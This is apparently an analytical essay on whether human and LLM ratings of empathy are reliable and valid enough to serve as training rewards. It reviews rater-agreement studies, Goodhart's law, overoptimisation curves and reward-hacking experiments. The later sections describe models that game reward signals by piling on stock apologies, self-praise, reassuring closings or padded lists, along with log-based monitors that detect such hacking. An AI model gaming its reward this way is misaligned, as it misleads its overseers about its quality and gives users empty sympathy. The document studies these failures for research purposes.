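Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used agreement among experts as their standard for judging LLMs. They took 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Fifty came from each of four datasets, which had 21 questions in total: three for Empathetic Dialogues, three for EPITOME, six for Lend an Ear and nine for Perceived Empathy. Three experts and three LLMs (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated every conversation on its dataset's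 questions, giving 3,150 ratings from each group. Crowdworkers supplied another 2,844.

The median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Between Gemini, which served as the LLM in the main comparisons, and the experts' median rating it was 0.60. For the crowdworkers and the experts, the 21 values in the preprint of 2025 have a median of 0.33, although the preprint's discussion puts it at 0.20. There is a wide spread behind all of these medians, as a selection from Kumar and colleagues shows:

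| Sub-component | Expert–expert (median pair) | Experts–LLM | Experts–crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
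| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Agreement between individual pairs of experts ranged from 0.11, for whether a reply was fluent, to 0.84, for Explorations. The LLM tended to agree more with the experts on sub-components where they agreed more with each other. This correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the crowd. Matthew Groh, a co-author, told Kellogg Insight, in *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." Dismissing emotions is a worrying exception, because the experts agreed moderately with each other but the LLM hardly agreed with them. A reward based on that judge could give a reply credit for validation but miss that another reply dismisses the user's emotions.

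The two headline figures are not quite comparable. Each expert was compared with one other expert, but the LLM was compared with the median of three, which is steadier. By the averaging formula, if each expert has a reliability of 0.58, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.81, and a fourth, equally reliable expert would correlate with that average at roughly √(0.58 × 0.81) = 0.69. The LLM's 0.60 is therefore somewhat below what another expert might achieve. Its prompt also contained three example conversations per dataset with the experts' scores, so it could have picked up their standards. The experts were co-authors of the paper, and one had trained with another. But coders in communication research usually practise together until they agree, and the experts did not do this on these questions, so Kumar and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound. Trained coders have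 reached an alpha of 0.73 on a different scale for supportive messages.

The crowdworkers were more generous than the experts, giving higher average scores on 18 of the 21 sub-components. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker found the same replies validating or understanding. Two experts never disagreed in this way. One supporter wrote a line beginning "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts read as brushing the problem aside. Of four crowdworkers, one called it validating, one encouraging, one understanding and one dismissive. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for good intentions.

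For EPITOME, the crowd ratings are the original labels. Sharma and colleagues trained the workers who made them and reported that these workers largely agreed with each other. The workers found strong interpretations, meaning clear signs of understanding, in 50% of the sampled conversations, while the experts found them in 20%. Raters trained together can evidently agree with each other and still apply a looser standard than specialists would, and a classifier trained on their labels learns the looser standard.

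Many of the sub-components were also redundant. Kumar and colleagues calculated how well the other ratings in a framework predict each one, using the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of variance that the other ratings explain. A factor of 10 means they explain 90%. In the experts' ratings, all three sub-components of Empathetic Dialogues and eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy had factors above 10. Raters asked how far a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen probably form one impression and report it in all six ratings. A reward that added up the six scores would count that impression six times, while appearing to measure empathy broadly.

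### Why reliable components favour markers

The two EPITOME questions at opposite ends of the table require different kinds of judgment. For Explorations, raters judge whether the responder tries to explore the other person's experiences, which they can usually settle by looking for a question. For Interpretations, they judge whether the responder communicates an understanding of those experiences, so they have to work out what the experiences were and whether the responder understood them. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast elsewhere, where experts agreed well about advice, questions and supporters who talked about themselves, but less well about what a supporter had understood.

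Selecting sub-components for reliability can cause construct under-representation, because the parts of empathy that raters find easiest to score tend to be its markers. For example, a developer who wants a dependable reward might drop every sub-component with a kappa below 0.5. For EPITOME, that would remove Interpretations and keep Explorations. In the reply to the woman who missed the care home's call, the question "Were you dreading what they'd say, or just worn out?" would then earn credit. The sentence before it, "You missed one call in two years of picking up", would not, although it is better evidence that the replier has followed her story.

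Keeping Interpretations also has a drawback, because with a reliability of 0.29, one expert's score could correlate at most 0.54 with any other measure, however accurate. A developer who dropped the question because it predicted little might lose the understanding it captures along with the noise.

This pattern does not always hold. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* reports the reverse order for utterances from real therapy sessions, with an ICC of 0.749 for interpretation and 0.601 for emotional reactions. Raters can also disagree about explicit markers. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged models' replies to a user whose delusions were growing. They agreed quite well on how far the model had recognised the problem (alpha 0.761), but poorly on emotional support (0.350) and least on a simple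 flag for referrals (0.171). Agreement seems to depend as much on how clearly a question defines its target as on whether the target is visible in the text. When kappa is low for ratings of understanding, it may therefore be better to write clearer instructions and train raters to use them than to drop the question.

### What the recipients reported

The people who described their problems for the Perceived Empathy dataset also rated how the replies made them feel. Kumar and colleagues compared these ratings with those of the crowd and the experts on six sub-components. The median kappa with the recipients was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

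If empathy means the effect on the recipient, the experts were the worse judges, and a developer who replaced crowdworkers with experts would get more reliable ratings that measured empathy less accurately. Kumar and colleagues offer another explanation: recipients may have given high ratings out of politeness towards someone who had tried to help, and crowdworkers may have been generous for similar reasons. The two groups' ratings would then be similar because both were inflated, even if crowdworkers had no insight into what recipients felt.

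The kappas don't show which of the two explanations is right, because a difference in the raters' overall level of scoring lowers kappa. In an invented example, recipients and crowdworkers use the same part of a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and have a kappa of 0.33. If the experts ranked every reply exactly as the crowdworkers did but scored each one two points lower, their kappa with the recipients would be only about 0.17. A correlation that ignores overall level would be more informative, as would a later measure that politeness affects less, such as whether recipients chose to write to the same supporter again.

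Even the crowd's 0.33 is low. Recipients know things about their situations that never appear in the text, and no outside rater can recover all of them. Close agreement with experts shows that an LLM judge can apply a framework as specialists do, but on these figures, expert ratings are weak evidence of how the woman feels when she reads the reply.

### Errors that raters share

Different raters can share the kind of irrelevant impression that linked the judge's two scores in the invented table. Let $T$ be the understanding a reply shows and $B$ its polish, unrelated to $T$, and suppose that every rater's score is

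$$x_j = 0.3\,T + 0.7\,B + e_j$$

with all variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and independent errors $e_j$. Two raters will correlate 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, the same number as the experts' median kappa. Yet each rater's score correlates only 0.3 with understanding. Hiring more raters barely helps. As their number grows, the reliability of the average approaches 1, but its correlation with understanding can't rise above 0.3/√0.58 = 0.39. The attenuation formula gives the same 0.39 as the "true" correlation, since it corrects for random error and treats everything the raters have in common as signal.

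Errors that raters share are more dangerous in a reward than random errors, which partly cancel over thousands of replies. If raters share a preference for polish, for example, polished replies score higher every time.

The three LLMs in the study by Kumar and colleagues agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did, with a median alpha of 0.60 against 0.55. Some of that agreement may come from shared habits, since language models learn from much of the same text. A single model's repeated scores can also agree with one another. The August 2026 revision of *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each score 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese three times. Fifteen counselling experts rated the same sessions, with eight to ten ratings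 for each. The models' repeated empathy scores were very stable, with ICCs from 0.84 to 0.93, but all four models rated overall quality 1.17 to 1.93 points above the experts' average on a five-point scale.

The judges' written reasons suggest why their ratings differed from the experts'. The judges often praised a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts complained of shallow reflection and too much direction. High run-to-run reliability does not rule out such a problem, because a judge can be highly consistent while making the same mistake every time.

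The experts in that study are an imperfect standard, though. A single expert's reliability was only 0.20 to 0.26 for most qualities, including empathy, and 0.03 for responding well to a client's arguments against changing. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so the counsellors had few occasions to show that skill. Averaging over the panel removes much of the random error from the other scores, but it could not make up for how rarely the experts could observe this skill.

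### When to trust an automated judge

A judge can rank replies correctly while scoring them all too high. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement on ranking from agreement on scores. They took 1,000 real or lightly reworked counselling questions and collected nine models' responses and one human response to each. Clinically trained experts and four LLM judges scored the responses on seven attributes. For empathy, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between judges and experts was 0.835 to 0.906 when differences in scoring level were ignored, but 0.288 to 0.499 when they were counted. The judges ordered the models much as the experts did but inflated their empathy scores by 0.58 to 0.82 points out of 5. Agreement was better on both measures for guidance and informativeness, and poor for most judges on relevance and safety.

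Badawi and colleagues recommend correcting a judge's inflated scores where the ranking is sound. That makes sense for evaluating a finished model, but a constant excess has no effect in training with Group Relative Policy Optimization, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score. Inflation distorts training only if the judge inflates some replies' scores more than others, for instance by overrating stock sympathy.

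The ranking result also applies less directly to training than it may seem. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations before computing the ICC, so it describes agreement about nine model averages. Averaging removes most of the noise, so a judge could rank the models well while being close to guessing when comparing two particular replies. A reward has to distinguish between individual replies, which usually come from one model and resemble one another. With only nine models, the ICC can also be imprecise. For GPT-4o's empathy scores, the interval around 0.835 runs from 0.331 to 0.891. Some of the poor results for safety may also come from a narrow range, since the experts' averages for the nine models were all between 4.46 and 4.96.

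Kumar and colleagues compared single conversations, which is closer to what a reward does, and found high agreement on some parts of empathy and low agreement on others. Together with the work of Badawi and of Kiuchi, these results support using LLM judges to apply clear criteria or to compare models whose quality differs widely. They give much less support for relying on a judge to detect small differences in understanding between similar replies, and training depends on those differences.

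### Experts who disagree for reasons

Low agreement can also be interpreted in more than one way. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented mental-health messages. Although the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising, their ICCs on the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Empathy and validation had an ICC of 0.204 and an alpha just below zero.

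Most of the disagreement among the three psychiatrists came from different standards rather than carelessness. In rating whether a reply was clear about the limits of AI, one gave high marks only if the model said outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another thought it was enough for the model to suggest professional help. In 96% of the cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2. Interviews suggested that one of the three looked first at possible harm, another at whether the user would stay engaged and seek help, and the third at cultural context. On empathy, the most lenient and the strictest psychiatrists were 1.24 points apart on average.

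Each psychiatrist's score could be a valid measure of what that psychiatrist meant by the term, but averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the three holds. The reliability formula gives the average of three raters an ICC of 0.525, up from 0.269 for one, but it assumes that the raters differ because of errors around a common target. If the psychiatrists have different targets, the average is only a stable compromise, and more data will not solve the problem. Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem with two psychologists who mean different things by "aggressiveness".

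Three raters are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would disagree, and any intraclass correlation (ICC) will be lower when the replies are all competent and differ little from each other. The raters also disagreed more about some models' replies than others'. Jafari and colleagues conclude that reliability measured on one system's replies may not hold for another's. Reliability measured early in training may likewise not hold for the same model's later replies.

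### Preferences that may not exist

Developers who learn a reward from human choices often do not address whether raters agree. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found that most major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections. Developers usually assume that each annotator has a preference and that the annotator's choice reveals it, with some noise.

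Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute the first half of this assumption. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. An answer with no opinion behind it, called a "non-attitude", contains no information about what the person values. A preference constructed on the spot contains some, but it may change with the context. Other answers result from a fault in the task, such as an annotator not reading the reply. The rest are genuine preferences, which can also be weak.

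Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for annotators who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs did. One annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating rose by about 13 points.

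In a closer look at PRISM, 25 of 44 cases counted as non-attitudes, but the 44 were selected because their ratings had changed, so the proportion cannot be generalized to all ratings. A harmless greeting is a poor test because it is unclear what a score out of 100 would mean for it. The consistent annotators in PluriHarms are not necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

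Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their argument. They expect preferences to be stable when one reply is clearly better. They also accept that if someone picks a reply in 75% of contexts, a reward model may reasonably treat this as a weak preference. They have not shown that removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. Their datasets consist of numerical ratings, and people may be more consistent when choosing between two replies.

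For empathy, the doubtful cases matter most. An annotator can easily see that an insult is worse than either reply to the woman, but choosing between the sympathetic reply and the specific one depends on whether comfort or attention to her situation comes to mind first. If annotators split evenly, they may be indifferent, they may be choosing on the mood of the moment, or half may firmly believe in comfort and half in specificity. The reward model learns equal scores in all three cases. Showing the same annotators the same pair a few weeks later would identify those with firm beliefs, because they would choose as before while the others would often switch. But consistent annotators can still hold different ideas of empathy, so someone would have to ask them what they take it to mean.

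## Why a valid measure can stop being valid when it is optimised

Suppose a team has solved its problems with raters. The annotators all take empathy to mean understanding the person who wrote, and their scores track it closely across thousands of conversations between people. A model trained on those scores may still end up with high marks and hardly more understanding than it had before. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

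1. Researchers validated the score on text that people wrote for their own purposes.
2. In that text, the markers of empathy and its substance, here understanding, occur together.
3. Training rewards whatever raises the score.
4. A model can produce markers without substance, often more cheaply than it can produce substance.
5. The old correlation therefore no longer supports reading a high score as a sign of substance.

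The trained model may well understand people, but evidence gathered before training no longer shows that it does. On Borsboom's causal account, the instrument may not have changed, since understanding may still raise the score as much as it did before. But a difference in understanding may no longer be the reason one model outscores another.

The first premise holds for the EPITOME labels, because the supporters on TalkLife never saw a score. For other rewards the premise must be looser, since reward models often learn from choices between model-written replies. It matters more whether the writer had already adapted to the score than whether the writer was a person or a model.

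The second premise is plausible for volunteers, since someone who types "I'm so sorry" to a stranger has usually read the post and has little to gain by pretending. But a validation sample can't show how a judge responds to a feature that never varies in it. People on a support forum seldom end a message by praising it, so if a judge gave higher scores for self-praise, testing it on their messages would be unlikely to expose the flaw.

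### When people have a reason to score well

Employers use personality questionnaires to choose staff, and applicants can guess which answers look good. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) pooled 33 studies that compared applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. A gap of 0.45 puts the average applicant above about two thirds of non-applicants. For some jobs, such as sales, the ranking of traits by size of gap was substantially different, which suggests that applicants inflate the traits they think the job requires.

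*Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* pools 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. Their average scores were moderately higher when they were applying. Because each person was tested in both situations, the difference can't be explained by conscientious people applying for more jobs. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* that validity was consistently lower when more depended on the result.

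The other well-known precedent is school testing. After American authorities began to press schools for higher test scores, the education researcher Daniel Koretz and others documented score inflation, in which scores rise by more than pupils' knowledge does. One such study, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* from the American research organisation RAND, examines how far gains on the state's test reflected real achievement.

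Test scores can become inflated without cheating. Suppose a curriculum has fifty topics, a test covers the same ten every year, and pupils have mastered 60% of each topic. Teachers then shift lesson time from the other forty topics to the tested ten. Mastery rises to 80% on the tested topics and falls to 55% on the others. The test score rises by 20 points, but average mastery of the curriculum is still (10 × 80 + 40 × 55)/50 = 60%.

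Critics of this research attribute the largest gains to lax test security and point out that coaching has modest effects in experiments. The dispute matters less for language models, because a policy in training submits many thousands of answers and receives a score for each. An applicant takes a test once or twice without seeing the scores, and has to do the job afterwards. However, a policy has to arrive by trial and error at the answers that an applicant knows at once will look good.

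### Where the gain goes

Let $S$ and $M$ be the amounts by which training increases substance and markers, both in score points, so that the score rises by $S + M$. Changing a model takes effort, which can stand for training steps, for the KL penalty or for how seldom the model writes such replies to begin with. If the cost of each change grows with its square, training solves

$$\max_{S,M}\; S + M - \frac{c_S S^2}{2} - \frac{c_M M^2}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = \frac{1}{c_S}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{c_M}$$

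If substance is ten times as hard to raise as markers ($c_S = 10$, $c_M = 1$), markers rise by 1 and substance by 0.1. Markers then account for about 91% of the 1.1-point gain, and treating the whole gain as improved understanding overstates that improvement elevenfold.

Even so, understanding has improved slightly. It falls only if substance and markers compete, for example for space in a reply of limited length. A term $kSM$ added to the cost represents this, because it makes each more expensive when there is more of the other. The solution becomes

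$$S = \frac{c_M - k}{c_S c_M - k^2}, \qquad M = \frac{c_S - k}{c_S c_M - k^2}$$

as long as $k^2$ is smaller than $c_S c_M$. With the same costs as before, substance falls once $k$ exceeds 1. At $k = 2$, markers rise by 1.33 and substance drops by 0.17, yet the score still goes up by 1.17. In the reply to the woman who missed the care home's call, this would mean cutting the question about what she was dreading to make room for a second apology.

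Candour can cause the same result even when there is enough space. Telling her that the call might be urgent is part of helping her, but a judge may mark the reply down for alarming her. If each unit of substance lowers the score by a net 0.2 points instead of raising it by 1, the policy's best choice is to reduce substance slightly, by 0.02.

In this model, limiting a marker, for example by giving no credit beyond the first apology, improves understanding only where the marker was crowding it out. Suppose the limit holds $M$ at 0.3. Without competition, substance rises by exactly 0.1 with or without the limit, although the limit makes the score easier to interpret because a quarter of the gain is now substance. With competition at $k = 2$, the limit turns a loss of 0.17 in substance into a gain of 0.04.

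### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. Donald Campbell, who devised the multitrait-multimethod table with Fiske, similarly observed that the more officials rely on a social statistic for decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

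The popular version makes no distinction between a measure that becomes slightly worse and one that becomes useless. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, needs only random error. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, to use the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get a better team than one picked at random, though a worse one than the players' height suggests. If a score is the sum of understanding $X$ and independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed, then selecting replies that score some amount above average yields only a fraction of that amount in understanding:

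$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If understanding and measurement error have equal variances, replies that score two points above average show, on average, one point more understanding. Under these assumptions, selecting more strongly for high scores always increases average understanding, so regressional Goodhart alone can't explain a decline.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between the measure and the construct fails. Wind gauges, for instance, may read low in winds stronger than they are designed for. Among volunteers, a message with two sympathetic sentences may well show more understanding than a message with none. If a classifier has learned that more sympathy is always better, a policy can raise its score by writing twelve such sentences, although no volunteer wrote that many.

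Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades. For example, volunteers who pay attention tend both to apologise and to notice details, but adding an apology to a reply doesn't make its writer pay attention.

The last variant, adversarial Goodhart, involves another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the possibly apocryphal story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In their model of this effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric. Self-praise fits this description well, because it hardly varies among human supporters.

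Whether optimising a measure merely stops helping or does harm depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the risk of harm is greater when the gap between measure and goal has a long tail, meaning that very large errors are uncommon but not negligibly so. A judge that is slightly wrong about everything may therefore be safer to optimise than one that is right about nearly every reply but wildly wrong about a few kinds, even if both have the same average agreement with human raters.

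### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They called its scores "gold" and used them to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a language model's output for the smaller models' scores.

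The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula applies to best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The second formula applies to reinforcement learning, where the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

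"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and $\beta$, which causes the decline in the gold score, mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL distance as a smaller policy's, although the study tested only two policy sizes.

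Later experiments used larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log(\text{comparisons}),\ \text{KL budget}\}}$$

If data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm of their number and raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that formulas like Gao's also describe methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In its experiments, correcting for reply length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Length is only one of the markers a policy can exploit.

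All these curves compare one scorer with another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. A policy could stay on the rising part of the curve and please raters more and more while its replies show less understanding.

### Dialogue scores used as rewards

Before LLM judges became common, researchers trained smaller models to score dialogue quality. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, used six such scores as rewards for the chatbot Blenderbot. They ran each experiment ten times and kept the run with the highest score, so the study was a deliberate search for weaknesses. The chatbot usually ended up giving everyone the same reply, copying the conversation back, or filling a fixed template with copied words.

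In one run, which used a dataset of conversations about emotional experiences, the chatbot came to answer nearly half of the test conversations with "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" This reply scores 0.333 on average when it is given to every test conversation, while replies written by people average 0.264. In another run, the user described a presentation that had gone well thanks to careful preparation. The reply began by contradicting this, then said "i'm sorry to hear that". It scored 9.07, while human replies averaged 7.61.

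The score involved in this second failure was the best validated of the six. On the same dataset, its correlation with human ratings of replies by people and ordinary chatbots was 0.57, compared with 0.29 for the score that favoured the stock reply. Yet a reply that simply copied the conversation scored 9.62. The correlation held for the replies that the raters saw, but none of those came from a system trained to raise the score.

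A similar problem has appeared in emotion recognition, where the reward should measure how correctly a model identifies what someone feels. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos, with no fixed vocabulary. The reward compared the model's list with human labels and grouped related words so that synonyms were not penalised. Because each extra word was another chance of a match, the model learned to write long lists.

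Lian and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a penalty for listing more words than the human labellers had. If the model listed six words where the labellers gave three, the penalties they tried would reduce the reward to 25%, 50% or 61%. All of them stopped the long lists, and accuracy fell only from 68.4 to between 67.4 and 68.1, so the padding had evidently contributed little to the final score. The remedy worked because the loophole was obvious and the human labels gave a definite number of words to aim for. There is no such target for the number of apologies in a sympathetic reply.

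### Biases added on purpose

When a policy is trained against an ordinary LLM judge, researchers can't easily tell which of the judge's preferences it has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents CHERRL, a test environment in which the experimenters add the bias themselves. One judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 against a rubric. A second judge checks for a single feature, such as self-praise, and adds half a point when it finds that feature. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, trains on the sum, and the experimenters track the two scores separately. The first judge is also an LLM, but in a small check its scores differed from those of two of the paper's authors by less than 0.1 on average.

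The experiments covered four biases and two tasks: following instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) and answering health questions (HealthBench). The experimenters dated the start of hacking to the step when the bonus had become a noticeable part of the reward and the feature was common among top-scoring replies. They also calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature occurred more often in good replies than in poor ones.

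| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | "Feel free" closings | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | "Empower" and similar words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Hacking tended to start later when the feature was correlated with poor replies. A proposed explanation is that ordinary training on quality reinforces a feature that accompanies good replies and suppresses one that doesn't. This is a problem for anyone who chooses markers because they accompany substance, since a policy would probably exploit those markers soonest. But the evidence comes from only six runs, and no odds ratio was far above 1. The ratio for the three-part format was also unstable, at 1.01 over the first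 30 steps and 0.86 over 60.

How easily the policy could produce a marker affected how quickly that marker spread. When asked directly, the untrained policy produced the three-part format only 66% of the time, but the other features at least 95% of the time. In training, the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring replies, whatever the size of the bonus, while "feel free" went from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps.

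Two of the eight combinations, reassuring closings in instruction following and the three-part format in health answers, produced no hacking. This is probably because the policy rarely wrote such things in those settings, so training had little to reinforce. The third premise should therefore be that training rewards whatever raises the score among the replies a policy actually tries. This limit does little to protect a reward for empathy from hacking, because language models often write stock sympathy.

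The final test results fit the distinction between markers that only cancel the gain from training and markers that displace substance in the answers. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without an added bias raised this to 47.4. Training with the bonus for reassuring closings raised it to only 43.2, which is still slightly above the untrained model. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On a separate test of instruction following, all three hacked models did worse than the untrained one.

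### When markers count, or substance is easy

The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, because for some constructs the markers are part of the construct itself. "Could you possibly" makes a request more polite even if the speaker feels no respect, and a formative construct is by definition made up of its markers. If empathy means the effect on the woman as she reads, an apology may comfort her whatever produced it, and some of the 91% would then count as real improvement.

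This objection fails if empathy means understanding, and it is only partly right about comfort. An apology from a stranger may be comforting because it suggests that somebody put effort into the message. If every chatbot reply opens with the same apology, readers may stop finding it comforting. Studies of people who received apologies from other people cannot show whether this will happen.

Another objection is that improving substance may be the easiest way for a capable model to get a high score. The untrained HealthBench model did improve when the judge had no added bias. In the example that compares the effort of adding substance with that of adding markers, substance makes up half the gain instead of 9% if the two take equal effort. But a more capable model may also produce markers more easily, so only the ratio of the two efforts matters.

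The weight that the judge gives to substance also matters. The invented raters gave understanding a weight of 0.3 and polish a weight of 0.7. Understanding contributes $w_S^2/c_S$ to the gain in score and polish contributes $w_M^2/c_M$, where $w_S$ and $w_M$ are the weights and $c_S$ and $c_M$ measure how hard each quality is to improve. If both are equally hard to improve, understanding supplies 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, of the gain. It would have to be more than five times easier to improve than polish to supply half. A strong policy may therefore still put most of its effort into polish if its judge gives little weight to understanding.

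### What a training log can reveal

Developers would like to notice the shift while training is still under way. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the simple case in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer and sometimes accepts wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers it accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. Correct answers then make up $p(1-q)$ of the total. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share rises from 20% to 40%, the reward has gone up but correct answers have fallen from 40% to 36%. In general, correctness falls whenever

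$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record alone can guarantee to detect wrong answers that the checker accepted. The record contains prompts, answers and the checker's verdicts, and it would be the same whichever accepted answers were wrong. Only further information about correctness can help, such as independent checks on some of the accepted answers. In an experiment, they used such checks to correct a language model's training, which reduced the wrong answers accepted and made the model's answers correct more often.

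The CHERRL experiments seem to contradict this, because they include a detector that finds the onset of hacking from training logs. The detector is an LLM agent that receives prompts, replies, rubrics and overall scores, but no information about the added bias. It compares early replies with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed and searches for the step where the change began. Across six runs, the better version's estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined a fixed sample of steps in isolation raised no alarm in three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

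The proof and the detector are compatible, because an LLM reads the log with a standard for good replies that doesn't come from the log. It can therefore recognise self-praise as a trick without a label. The detector was less reliable at identifying what had gone wrong. For the run that rewarded polite or reassuring closings, one version identified the problem as commentary on the reply itself, and the other identified it as wordiness.

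An empathy reward would make this harder, since people disagree about which phrases are tricks. If a model began to end every reply with "please be gentle with yourself", a detector could identify when the change began to within a few dozen training steps. To find out whether the phrase had replaced anything useful, a developer would need audits that do not depend on the reward, such as checks of whether replies still fit the user's situation or reports from the people who received them.

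## Empathy scored from the text of a reply

To judge whether "please be gentle with yourself" has replaced anything useful, an auditor must first decide what an empathic reply should contain or achieve. Psychologists disagree on this. Hall and Schwartz, who studied how researchers use the word "empathy", note that it covers a wide range of feelings, behaviours and skills, and suggest that it isn't always the most helpful word for what people mean.

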